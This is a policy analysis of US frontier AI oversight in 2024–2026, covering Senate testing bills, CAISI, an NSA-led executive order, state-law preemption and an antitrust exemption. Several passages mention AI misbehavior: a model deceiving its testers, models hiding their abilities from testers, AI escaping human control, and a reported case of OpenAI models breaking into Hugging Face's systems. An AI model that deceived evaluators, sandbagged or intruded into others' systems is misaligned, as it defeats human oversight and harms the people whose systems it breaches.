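Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* with two Democrats, another Republican and an independent. Nine months later, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The table draws on the texts of both bills.

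| | Romney bill (S. 5616) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, available to US users, and either general-purpose or built for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work | Above 10^26 operations, for use in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Harms tested for | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Loss of control, deception of operators, use as a weapon by adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and erosion of civil liberties, competition and labor markets |
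| Agency in charge | A new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department | The Energy Department |
| Who runs the test | The developer, using the office's evaluation | The department |
| Power to block release | Yes, if the developer has not reduced the risks enough | Only if the developer does not take part |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day |
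| Committee | Senate Commerce | Senate Commerce |

Under the Romney bill, the new office would have a year to design an evaluation and set a "baseline risk", meaning how far a person could get toward a weapon or cyberattack without a covered frontier model. A developer planning a release would run the evaluation and send the office the results. The office could then open a review and would have to finish it within 90 days. If it found the safeguards insufficient, it could prohibit the release but would have to explain why.

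Suppose testers with a new model got much further in planning a nerve-agent attack than testers with only textbooks and the internet. The office would then ask whether the model's safeguards reliably kept that help from ordinary users. This baseline would have weakened Anthropic's defense of Fable 5, which was that other companies' models could do the same things. If those models were also above 10^26 operations, that defense would count for little, because the office would compare the new model with having no frontier model at all.

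The Romney bill had two gaps. It did not expressly require a developer to wait for the review to end before releasing the model, although Commerce could have set timelines for this by regulation. It also defined release as giving someone outside the company access, so the review would not have covered a model that a developer used only internally.

The bill would also have written into law Biden's 2023 reporting requirement for large computing clusters and required chip sellers and cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have chosen mandatory security standards for protecting model weights.

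The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the government much deeper access to models but less power over their release. Developers would have to give the Energy Department their code, training data and model weights on request. The department would run classified tests, including attempts to break the model's safeguards, and give the company a formal report. The bill sets no passing score, so a developer that took part in the testing could release a model even if it had deceived its testers.

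The bill's sponsors intended the tests mainly to provide evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The program would also have to develop options for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence", meaning AI that can outperform people at most tasks and evade their control. The bill lists nationalization as one option. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

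The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could cover a model before its release, since its definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a large training run. This matters because some dangerous behavior occurs inside companies. OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An unreleased model was involved, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

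However, the bill's definitions are loose. Its "loss-of-control scenario" includes any system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions. Read literally, that covers a customer-service bot that answers in French when told to use English. The labor-market and civil-liberties harms also have little to do with national security, so the bill is less clearly a national-security measure than the Romney bill.

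### Referral to the Commerce Committee

The Senate referred both bills to its Commerce Committee. The Romney bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department and regulated commercial products. Its focus on weapons did not give the Armed Services Committee jurisdiction, nor did the cosponsorship of Jack Reed of Rhode Island, who chaired that committee at the time.

Romney introduced his bill the day after the Senate passed the fiscal 2025 defense bill, too late to attach his bill as a rider, and he retired two weeks later. The science-policy tracker FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists no action after introduction, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* marks the bill as defunct. As of June 2026, the latest action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill was its September 2025 referral, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. That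 bill will also lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

The fiscal 2026 defense act includes neither bill's testing duty. The closest provisions in that act and the fiscal 2027 bills, such as section 1533 and the Foushee amendment, cover only the Pentagon's own AI. The exception is the proposed NSA test-bed, which would depend on developers' consent.

### CAISI's voluntary agreements

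The government already tests frontier models through CAISI. The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, but its core work stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two earlier agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure what a model could do for someone who got past them. The agreements also allow testing in classified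 settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

Tom's Hardware reported that every major US laboratory was now participating, but Meta was not among the five participants. CAISI can neither compel a developer to submit a model nor stop a release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public information about the tests.

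CAISI also has no permanent basis in statute, so the administration can reshape it easily. In spring 2026 officials forced out its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. Burns had given up his Anthropic equity to take the position.

### Executive Order 14409

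On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that added a second voluntary system with the National Security Agency (NSA) in the leading role. The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

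The order also told officials to design a framework with three voluntary steps. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. It can also work with the government to choose those partners. Because those partners receive the model before the public does, a public release could come more than 30 days after the government first gets access.

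The order's threshold is classified, unlike the computing threshold in the Senate bills, so a developer has to ask the NSA whether a model crosses it. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so under the order's text, the ability to help design a pathogen would not qualify a model. The order involves CAISI only indirectly, by requiring officials to consult its parent agency.

In section 3(c) of the order, Trump stated that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for new models. Ten days later, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this a stark contradiction. Legally, the two are consistent, because the disclaimer covers only one section of the order and another section preserves agencies' existing powers. But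 a developer reading the disclaimer would have had little reason to expect the letter.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26, but instead gave them to a small group of partners. It said it did so at the government's request, after showing officials its plans and the models' abilities. The White House vetted the partners, according to Lau and colleagues. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" in a public post. In a leaked memo, he said the company hoped to agree on a more "sustainable" approach for future launches.

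According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. OpenAI released the models the next day, 13 days after the original date. Google also said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

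The government had therefore delayed a major commercial product without a statute, a license requirement or a finished framework. The Center for American Progress argues that the system is voluntary in name only, because the Anthropic controls serve as an implicit threat. OpenAI accepted the request on the same day that Commerce partly eased those controls, which supports this argument. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, including its business with the Pentagon. Neither the government nor OpenAI has publicly explained what officials learned during the 13-day delay, so the public cannot judge whether it made anyone safer.

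### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline and presented it to companies at the White House on August 4. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed basic points that remained unclear in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models the framework covers.

Nolan gives the fullest account, based on unnamed sources and other press reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national-security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers should submit versions that are nearly ready for launch. A mix of officials, rather than one agency, conducts the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and the company may have to limit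 its employees' use of it.

If the reports are right, that last condition goes further than the Romney bill because it restricts use inside the company. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, including those from Chinese companies that worry officials most. Open-weight developers avoid the review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

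Companies that were not briefed might have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out before the meeting.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord cannot be enforced in court.

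### The argument for a mandatory test

In a blog post responding to Trump's June order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for more than the order provided. His proposal, summarized by Lau and colleagues, would require third-party testing and let the government block high-risk releases. The tests would cover the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI that improves itself without human direction.

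Amodei's proposal combines a power to block releases, similar to the Romney bill's, with testing for loss of control, similar to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's. Neither Senate bill relies mainly on outside testers. Amodei's support carries some weight because such a law would regulate his own company, Anthropic. But Anthropic is large enough to afford the testing, and a smaller competitor might not be.

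The basic argument for mandatory testing is that the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service warns that the June order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. A developer that volunteers also loses time to one that does not, so each company has a reason to hold back even if all would accept a common rule. A legal requirement for every developer would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies the United States can regulate.

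The events of summer 2026 also let supporters argue that a statute could limit officials as well as companies, because officials were already deciding when companies could release models. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It worries that without such limits a president could favor a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a new model, though it presents both cases as hypothetical.

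Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agrees that Congress should write the rules but does not want national-security agencies to run them. She told Nolan's newsletter that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The FRONTIER Act, of which she is a sponsor, would rely on audits under civilian oversight.

### Delay

Companies' first objection is delay. A May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump settled on 30 days. Under the Romney bill, a developer that lost its first review could request a second and then appeal to the Commerce Secretary, and each of the three stages could last 90 days. Going through all three could delay a model by about nine months,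 and competitors might have replaced it by then.

Most releases would wait much less. The Romney office would not have to review every model, and GPT-5.6 waited 13 days. Delay can also be useful if defenders get the model first, as they do through trusted-partner access, because they can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have it.

Short reviews may miss problems, as the Congressional Research Service warns about the 30-day window. Testing earlier would reduce the delay, but an early version may behave differently from the finished product. The framework reportedly favors testing nearly finished models, which makes the results more relevant but makes the company wait when delay is most expensive.

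### Leaks and secret standards

Testing, like the reporting rule that Commerce proposed in 2024, would put sensitive company information in federal systems, which the Congressional Research Service warns could become a target. The risk is greatest under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because the Energy Department could demand a model's weights, and a spy who copied them would have the model. The department has long experience protecting nuclear secrets, but a new program would still give spies another place to steal weights from.

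A law could reduce this risk by leaving the weights with the developer. The Romney bill would ordinarily have done so, since the developer would run the evaluation and send in only the results, though officials could ask for more material if they needed it. But a company may not look very hard for dangers that would delay its own product. It might be better for government testers to run their own tests on the developer's systems, without taking a copy of the weights.

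Secrecy about the standards has drawn more criticism than the risk of leaks. In a post quoted by Forlini, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the country cannot have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. ARI compared the framework to a rulebook that only the companies can read. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, said the government's approval requirements "change constantly", though he was not a neutral observer because he was about to join OpenAI.

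Officials do have reasons to classify some of the tests. A published test of hacking ability could show attackers which techniques worry the government. A developer could also train a model to do well on published questions without making it safer. Those reasons justify keeping the questions secret, but not the rules about who must take the test, how long it lasts or how to challenge the result. The Romney bill came closer to that division, since its office would have had to issue regulations and give Congress the rubrics it used to judge results.

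### Whether agencies could do the work

Neither bill provided clearly adequate resources. The Romney bill authorized $50 million and let the office hire up to 50 people outside normal civil-service rules to compete for experts. *Review* (2025), from the security-legislation blog Chemical Facility Security News, points out that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up its program and no new money. The June order has the same weakness, since it relies on existing funds. *Review* also considers the Hawley–Blumenthal bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" because the department could penalize companies that withheld information.

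The task may still be manageable. Commerce estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies would cross a similar threshold, and CAISI has already run dozens of evaluations without any legal power to demand models. Reviewing results for every release and defending a refusal against a company's lawyers would be harder, and the office would need technical staff who could explain their findings. Third-party testers, as Amodei proposes, would reduce the government's workload, but they may hesitate to report unfavorable results if developers pay them.

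### Constitutional limits

A power to block a model's release may conflict with the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", orders that stop speech before anyone can hear it. The blogger thezvi reports in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that Ball called the First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI. Ball also asked who outside the laboratories would have standing to bring a case.

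First Amendment protection probably depends on what the government restricts. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and what people write with a model is likely protected too. The case for protecting model weights is weaker, because they are numbers that operate a machine and nobody reads them to learn an opinion. A rule against releasing weights that help make nerve agents would be easier to defend than a rule about what a model may say on politics.

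In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and to allow prompt court review. The Romney bill included deadlines, written explanations and an appeal within the Commerce Department, but it did not provide for prompt court review. It also limited testing to weapons and cyber risks, which would have made it harder for officials to block a model for its opinions. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would stop a release only when a developer does not take part in testing, so it is less of a prior restraint. But its broader list of harms would give officials more scope to examine how a model handles political subjects.

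Licensing by executive action alone is harder to defend in court. The Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic importance, and Congress has not clearly authorized any agency to approve frontier models. A testing statute would supply that authorization, but the courts would still decide whether its limits on speech were constitutional.

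## State-law preemption, antitrust and committee jurisdiction

Both Senate testing bills went to the Commerce Committee and stayed there. Supporters of two other measures on commercial AI tried to put them in the annual defense bill instead. In 2025 the White House and House Republican leaders wanted the fiscal 2026 act to block state AI laws. In 2026 two senators, one from each party, wanted the fiscal 2027 act to let rival AI developers cooperate on security and jointly postpone models without antitrust liability.

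Both measures applied to the whole industry, not just the Pentagon's suppliers, though neither would have put a duty on a developer. Their subjects fell under the jurisdiction of the commerce and judiciary committees, whose consent a broad safety rule might also need.

### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, matters to frontier safety because some states have imposed duties directly on developers that Congress has not. In September 2025, for example, California enacted a law requiring large frontier developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. A federal law that blocked state rules without replacing them would remove these duties.

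Supporters of preemption first tried to pass it through President Trump's tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 in May 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, from the privacy association IAPP. The moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, except those imposing criminal penalties. It came from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had jurisdiction.

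The Senate took up the bill under budget reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes provisions that are mainly about policy rather than money. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired Senate Commerce, led the rewriting of the moratorium to fit those rules, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. His committee's June draft dropped the ban and instead required states to pause their AI rules if they wanted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure, as Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) reported.

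Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. She withdrew during the final voting session and joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the moratorium (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1. The moratorium had been the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025)).

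The margin exaggerates the opposition. After the compromise collapsed, supporters had little reason to defend the provision, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill, voted to keep it. Jim Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, said that hours earlier the provision had seemed like it might survive, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Still, supporters could not hold a Senate majority for the moratorium, even though the responsible committee in each chamber had written a version of it.

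### The attempt in the fiscal 2026 defense bill

By mid-November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was leading an effort to add the moratorium to the defense bill, which was already in closed negotiation. *Moratorium on state AI regulation reemerges as defense policy bill moves* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that opponents were mobilizing for the second time that year. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported that the White House and its allies were still pressing for the moratorium on December 1.

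The industry's public case for preemption was about cost. In November the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The number enacted is the better measure of companies' compliance burden, though few of those laws concern frontier safety.

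Members of both parties objected to putting the provision in the defense bill. Mike Rogers, the chairman of House Armed Services, said he would oppose it, citing the custom that riders need agreement from the leaders of the responsible committees. Democratic Senators Baldwin and Kelly said Congress had better places to write AI policy. On December 2 Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but that leaders were "still looking at other places", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Negotiators left the provision out, and Congress passed the act that month.

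Cruz, the Senate Commerce chairman, supported preemption, so the objection was not an attempt by him to protect his committee's jurisdiction. The custom Rogers cited also calls for consent from the senior minority members. On Senate Commerce that was Maria Cantwell of Washington, who had opposed the moratorium in July.

### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to the part of a federal broadband program's money not needed to build networks. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that other agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants from states whose laws conflicted with Trump's policy. Sacks said the administration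 would not target state laws protecting children online.

The order binds federal agencies but cannot displace state law. Displacing a state law requires a federal statute, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made this objection and said his state would continue to regulate AI. The administration justified the order partly by citing competition with China, as Trump had done for the defense rider.

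Agencies have since tried to supply the missing legal authority. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement about state AI laws such as Colorado's. Under the statement, federal law would implicitly preempt such laws wherever they conflict with a "federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

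Lawsuits may pressure a state even without a ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had decided the cases. EPIC says the replacement, which relies mainly on notices, dropped important safety and testing requirements. Colorado had already postponed the original act in 2025, so the suits may have hurried a change that was coming anyway. By contrast, Connecticut adopted a broad AI law despite CCIA's request for a veto.

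In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress had not enacted one by early December, and the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was being redrafted to preserve stricter state laws.

### What the antitrust exemption would allow

The fiscal 2027 proposal came from Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. They publicly justified it as a response to distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Schiff's office, cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Developers notice such attacks first, but the sponsors argue that developers hesitate to share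 information because competitors who coordinate risk an antitrust suit. The proposal copies some of the approach of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which already protects companies that exchange information about hacking.

Later in July, Schiff and Banks introduced the proposal as a stand-alone bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It covers far more than distillation. Companies could cooperate against the potential for AI to:

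- be stolen, weaponized or developed by China or another listed foreign adversary in a way that threatens national security;
- substantially help someone make chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- seriously disrupt critical infrastructure;
- escape the control of the people or agencies responsible for overseeing it;
- improve itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.

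The list includes most of the risks that advocates of frontier safety rules worry about, and security flaws that could lead to them also count. Companies could share information, staff, software and data about these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of a model.

Suppose three developers discover that a new training method teaches models to hide their abilities from testers, and they agree not to release models trained that way for three months. They would first have to send the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the pause, but they would not have to wait for approval. If a customer sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the pause if the companies failed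 to prove this, or if the pause was likely to increase AI security risks overall, as it might if a less careful foreign developer took the lead in the meantime.

The proposal would give companies a permission rather than impose a direct duty, a contract condition or a directive. A developer that wanted to release a dangerous model could ignore its competitors' agreement without breaking any law.

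### Arguments over a joint slowdown

Permitting AI developers to slow down together would change antitrust law more than permitting them to share threat information. When competitors agree to withhold a product, courts usually condemn the agreement with little inquiry into their motives. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Courts could reject a similar safety defense from AI developers that paused together to prevent harm, and a successful private plaintiff can collect triple damages.

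Supporters can argue that a joint pause removes the commercial disadvantage a developer faces when it delays a model alone. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, said companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats.

Critics worry that the largest companies would use safety as a reason to restrain competition. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether it would strengthen the biggest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, which cited The Hill. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as an attempt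 to keep out competitors, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The details of the Schiff–Banks bill give the critics some support. Its ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts applies only to information sharing, although a release from Sen. Jim Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the ban as a general safeguard. The bill has no equivalent ban for joint slowdowns, perhaps because an agreement to withhold models would be hard to distinguish from some of the banned conduct. The bill would also keep the companies' notices secret, so a smaller competitor might never learn of a pause that affected it.

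However, the purpose test is strict enough that companies might not rely on the exemption. A joint pause would usually save each of them money on computing and marketing, and they would have to convince a court that these savings played at most an insubstantial part in the decision. Gail Slater, who headed the Antitrust Division earlier in Trump's second term and is now at the think tank American Compass, considers the exemption well designed to limit the risk to competition. Her statement discusses information sharing but does not mention slowdowns.

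Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already offers another way to get antitrust protection. Competitors can join a voluntary agreement that the president initiates if the attorney general finds that a national-defense objective requires it and that no less restrictive method would work. The government ordinarily has to publish the agreement. Trump has used section 708 to expand munitions production and the supply of nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. He could try it for AI security without a new statute, but the administration's reaction in October makes that unlikely. The Schiff–Banks bill would instead leave the initiative to the companies.

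### The exemption's path through Congress

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, filed a House version with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June. It would have required companies to notify the FTC as well as the attorney general of a joint slowdown. The House passed its defense bill on July 22. Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced the separate bill the next day, which suggests that Latta's amendment had not made it into the House text.

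In the Senate, Schiff and Banks filed their amendment on July 13, one of 108 amendments to the defense bill that the Congressional Record (2026) lists for that day. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", a routine step that left it available for a later vote. On July 14 Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defense bill over the president's military actions involving Iran and the bill's overall cost, not over antitrust.

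The July 13 text defined the risks more loosely than the separate bill that followed. It included harm to "national economic security" from disrupted infrastructure, which Schiff and Banks later dropped. It protected exchanges of information to coordinate a delay in a joint slowdown, while the later bill also protects the agreement to delay. The later bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026) still listed it there with no later action.

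*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 17 that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier that year. The exemption was probably not in the bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved, since Schiff and Banks were still filing their text as an amendment in mid-July. Most likely, the bill's managers had agreed to include it in their own package of amendments, which was also expected to contain three bills on chip exports. The report's past tense suggests that the exemption had been dropped by September, but nothing in the congressional record explains why. Negotiators had not released the final text by early December and could still have restored it.

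### Documented lobbying and its limits

Companies and trade groups lobby openly on some provisions in the final text. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that 35 business associations, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, wrote to the leaders of both Armed Services Committees on November 1, 2026. The coalition asked the leaders to keep section 1706 of the House bill, which would extend the 2015 cyber threat-sharing law through 2035.

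Industry groups also openly opposed a Senate proposal to require publicly traded defense contractors to get Pentagon approval before buying back shares or paying dividends. In Semafor's *Restrictions on defense stock buybacks*, Neil Bradley of the Chamber of Commerce called it a "power grab" by Congress and predicted that companies with little defense business would give up their contracts rather than accept it. AI vendors could respond the same way to a strict safety condition.

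The public evidence on the two AI measures is thinner. For preemption, it includes on-the-record statements by Rogers and Scalise, CCIA's estimate, and reports that a coalition of technology companies wanted the provision. This evidence establishes who wanted preemption and that the chairman of House Armed Services opposed adding it, but not which members the companies met or whether opposition from governors and advocacy groups changed any negotiator's mind.

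*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, lists 14 endorsers of the separate bill on the antitrust exemption. They include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign on risks from advanced AI. Google was the only frontier developer among the 14. Supporting that bill is not evidence that the endorsers lobbied the defense negotiators. The objections that lawmakers and smaller companies raised in September also don't show that anyone asked the negotiators to remove the exemption.

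Federal lobbying disclosures rarely settle such questions. Lobbyists must report each quarter their clients, the issues and bills they worked on, and the chambers or agencies they contacted. They do not have to name the members or staff they met or disclose the wording they requested. A report that mentions the defense bill and AI could therefore cover lobbying to add a provision, remove it or change one definition.

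### Jurisdiction as a reason and as a pretext

The custom Rogers described is real, but jurisdiction does not fully explain the outcome of the preemption fight. The Senate removed the moratorium from the July budget bill even though the responsible committees had drafted it. A year after Scalise said he was looking for another bill to carry preemption, supporters had not passed it, which suggests that the defense bill's jurisdictional limits were not the only obstacle. The custom also requires agreement from senior members of both parties, so the responsible leaders' lack of agreement partly reflected Democratic opposition. The custom may also have given Republicans a way to refuse Trump's request without defending state AI laws.

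Rogers's insistence on the custom still helped to prevent party leaders from inserting the moratorium into the final defense text over the committees' objections. In July, senators could vote on the moratorium separately, and reject it, because they could offer amendments to the budget bill. The final defense text would have allowed no separate vote, so the moratorium might have become law in December despite its defeat in July.

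The antitrust case is harder to judge, because no committee leader appears to have publicly objected to the exemption on jurisdictional grounds. The Judiciary Committees have a clear claim to jurisdiction over antitrust. Schiff sits on Senate Judiciary, and Darrell Issa, a California Republican who cosponsored the House bill, sits on House Judiciary. But neither committee's chair nor its senior minority member is listed as a sponsor.

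If the exemption did reach the Senate managers' package, Senate Judiciary leaders may already have agreed to it. Every amendment in the fiscal 2025 package had the support of both parties, the relevant committees and Senate leaders, according to Akin's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024). If they had agreed, the obstacle would have been somewhere else, such as the House or the stalled Senate floor debate. But the managers may have included the exemption only provisionally while they waited for Judiciary's answer.

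Section 1706 shows that a liability shield outside the Armed Services Committees' usual subjects can get into a defense bill. But it renews a law that companies have used for a decade, and it has broad industry support. The antitrust exemption would have let the largest AI companies decide together when to release models, so it was likely to meet opposition on its merits in any committee.

### The proposed select panel on AI

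After the November 2026 elections, Democrats had to decide whether to change how House committees handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January, had declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. By November some incoming chairs were lobbying against a panel that might take subjects away from their committees, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. The account does not name the chairs.

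Senate Democrats had a similar choice. On December 1, they chose Chuck Schumer of New York as party leader over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who supported a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer has not taken a position on the committee.

The effect of a select panel would depend on the powers the House gave it. A panel that could write legislation might draft a single frontier AI bill covering commerce, antitrust and export controls, so sponsors would need fewer approvals. If the panel could only hold hearings and issue reports, the existing committees could still block a bill. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming over objections from John Dingell, the chairman of Energy and Commerce, and the House gave it no power to write legislation. House members have also started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Whitesides among its leaders. It plans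 to help write bills, but a caucus has no formal authority over them.

The lobbying against a select panel is the clearest evidence that committee leaders care about jurisdiction for its own sake. In the preemption and antitrust cases, procedural objections could have concealed a dislike of the policy, but the panel had no bill yet, so the chairs who opposed it had no policy to object to.

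## The FRONTIER Act and chip controls at the end of 2026

A select panel with the power to write legislation would probably start from the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the main House bill on frontier developers. Introduced in July 2026, it was still being rewritten that November by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Other lawmakers pushed to include limits on chip sales to China in the fiscal 2027 defense bill, and by early December they had the approvals they needed. Both the FRONTIER Act and the chip limits would put direct duties on technology companies.

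### From the Great American AI Act to H.R. 9925

On June 4, 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It covered companies that had trained the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. The draft would have required them to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors to check compliance every six months. It would also have written CAISI into law, with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States could have kept regulating how people use AI but not how companies build it. The auditing duties and the block on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

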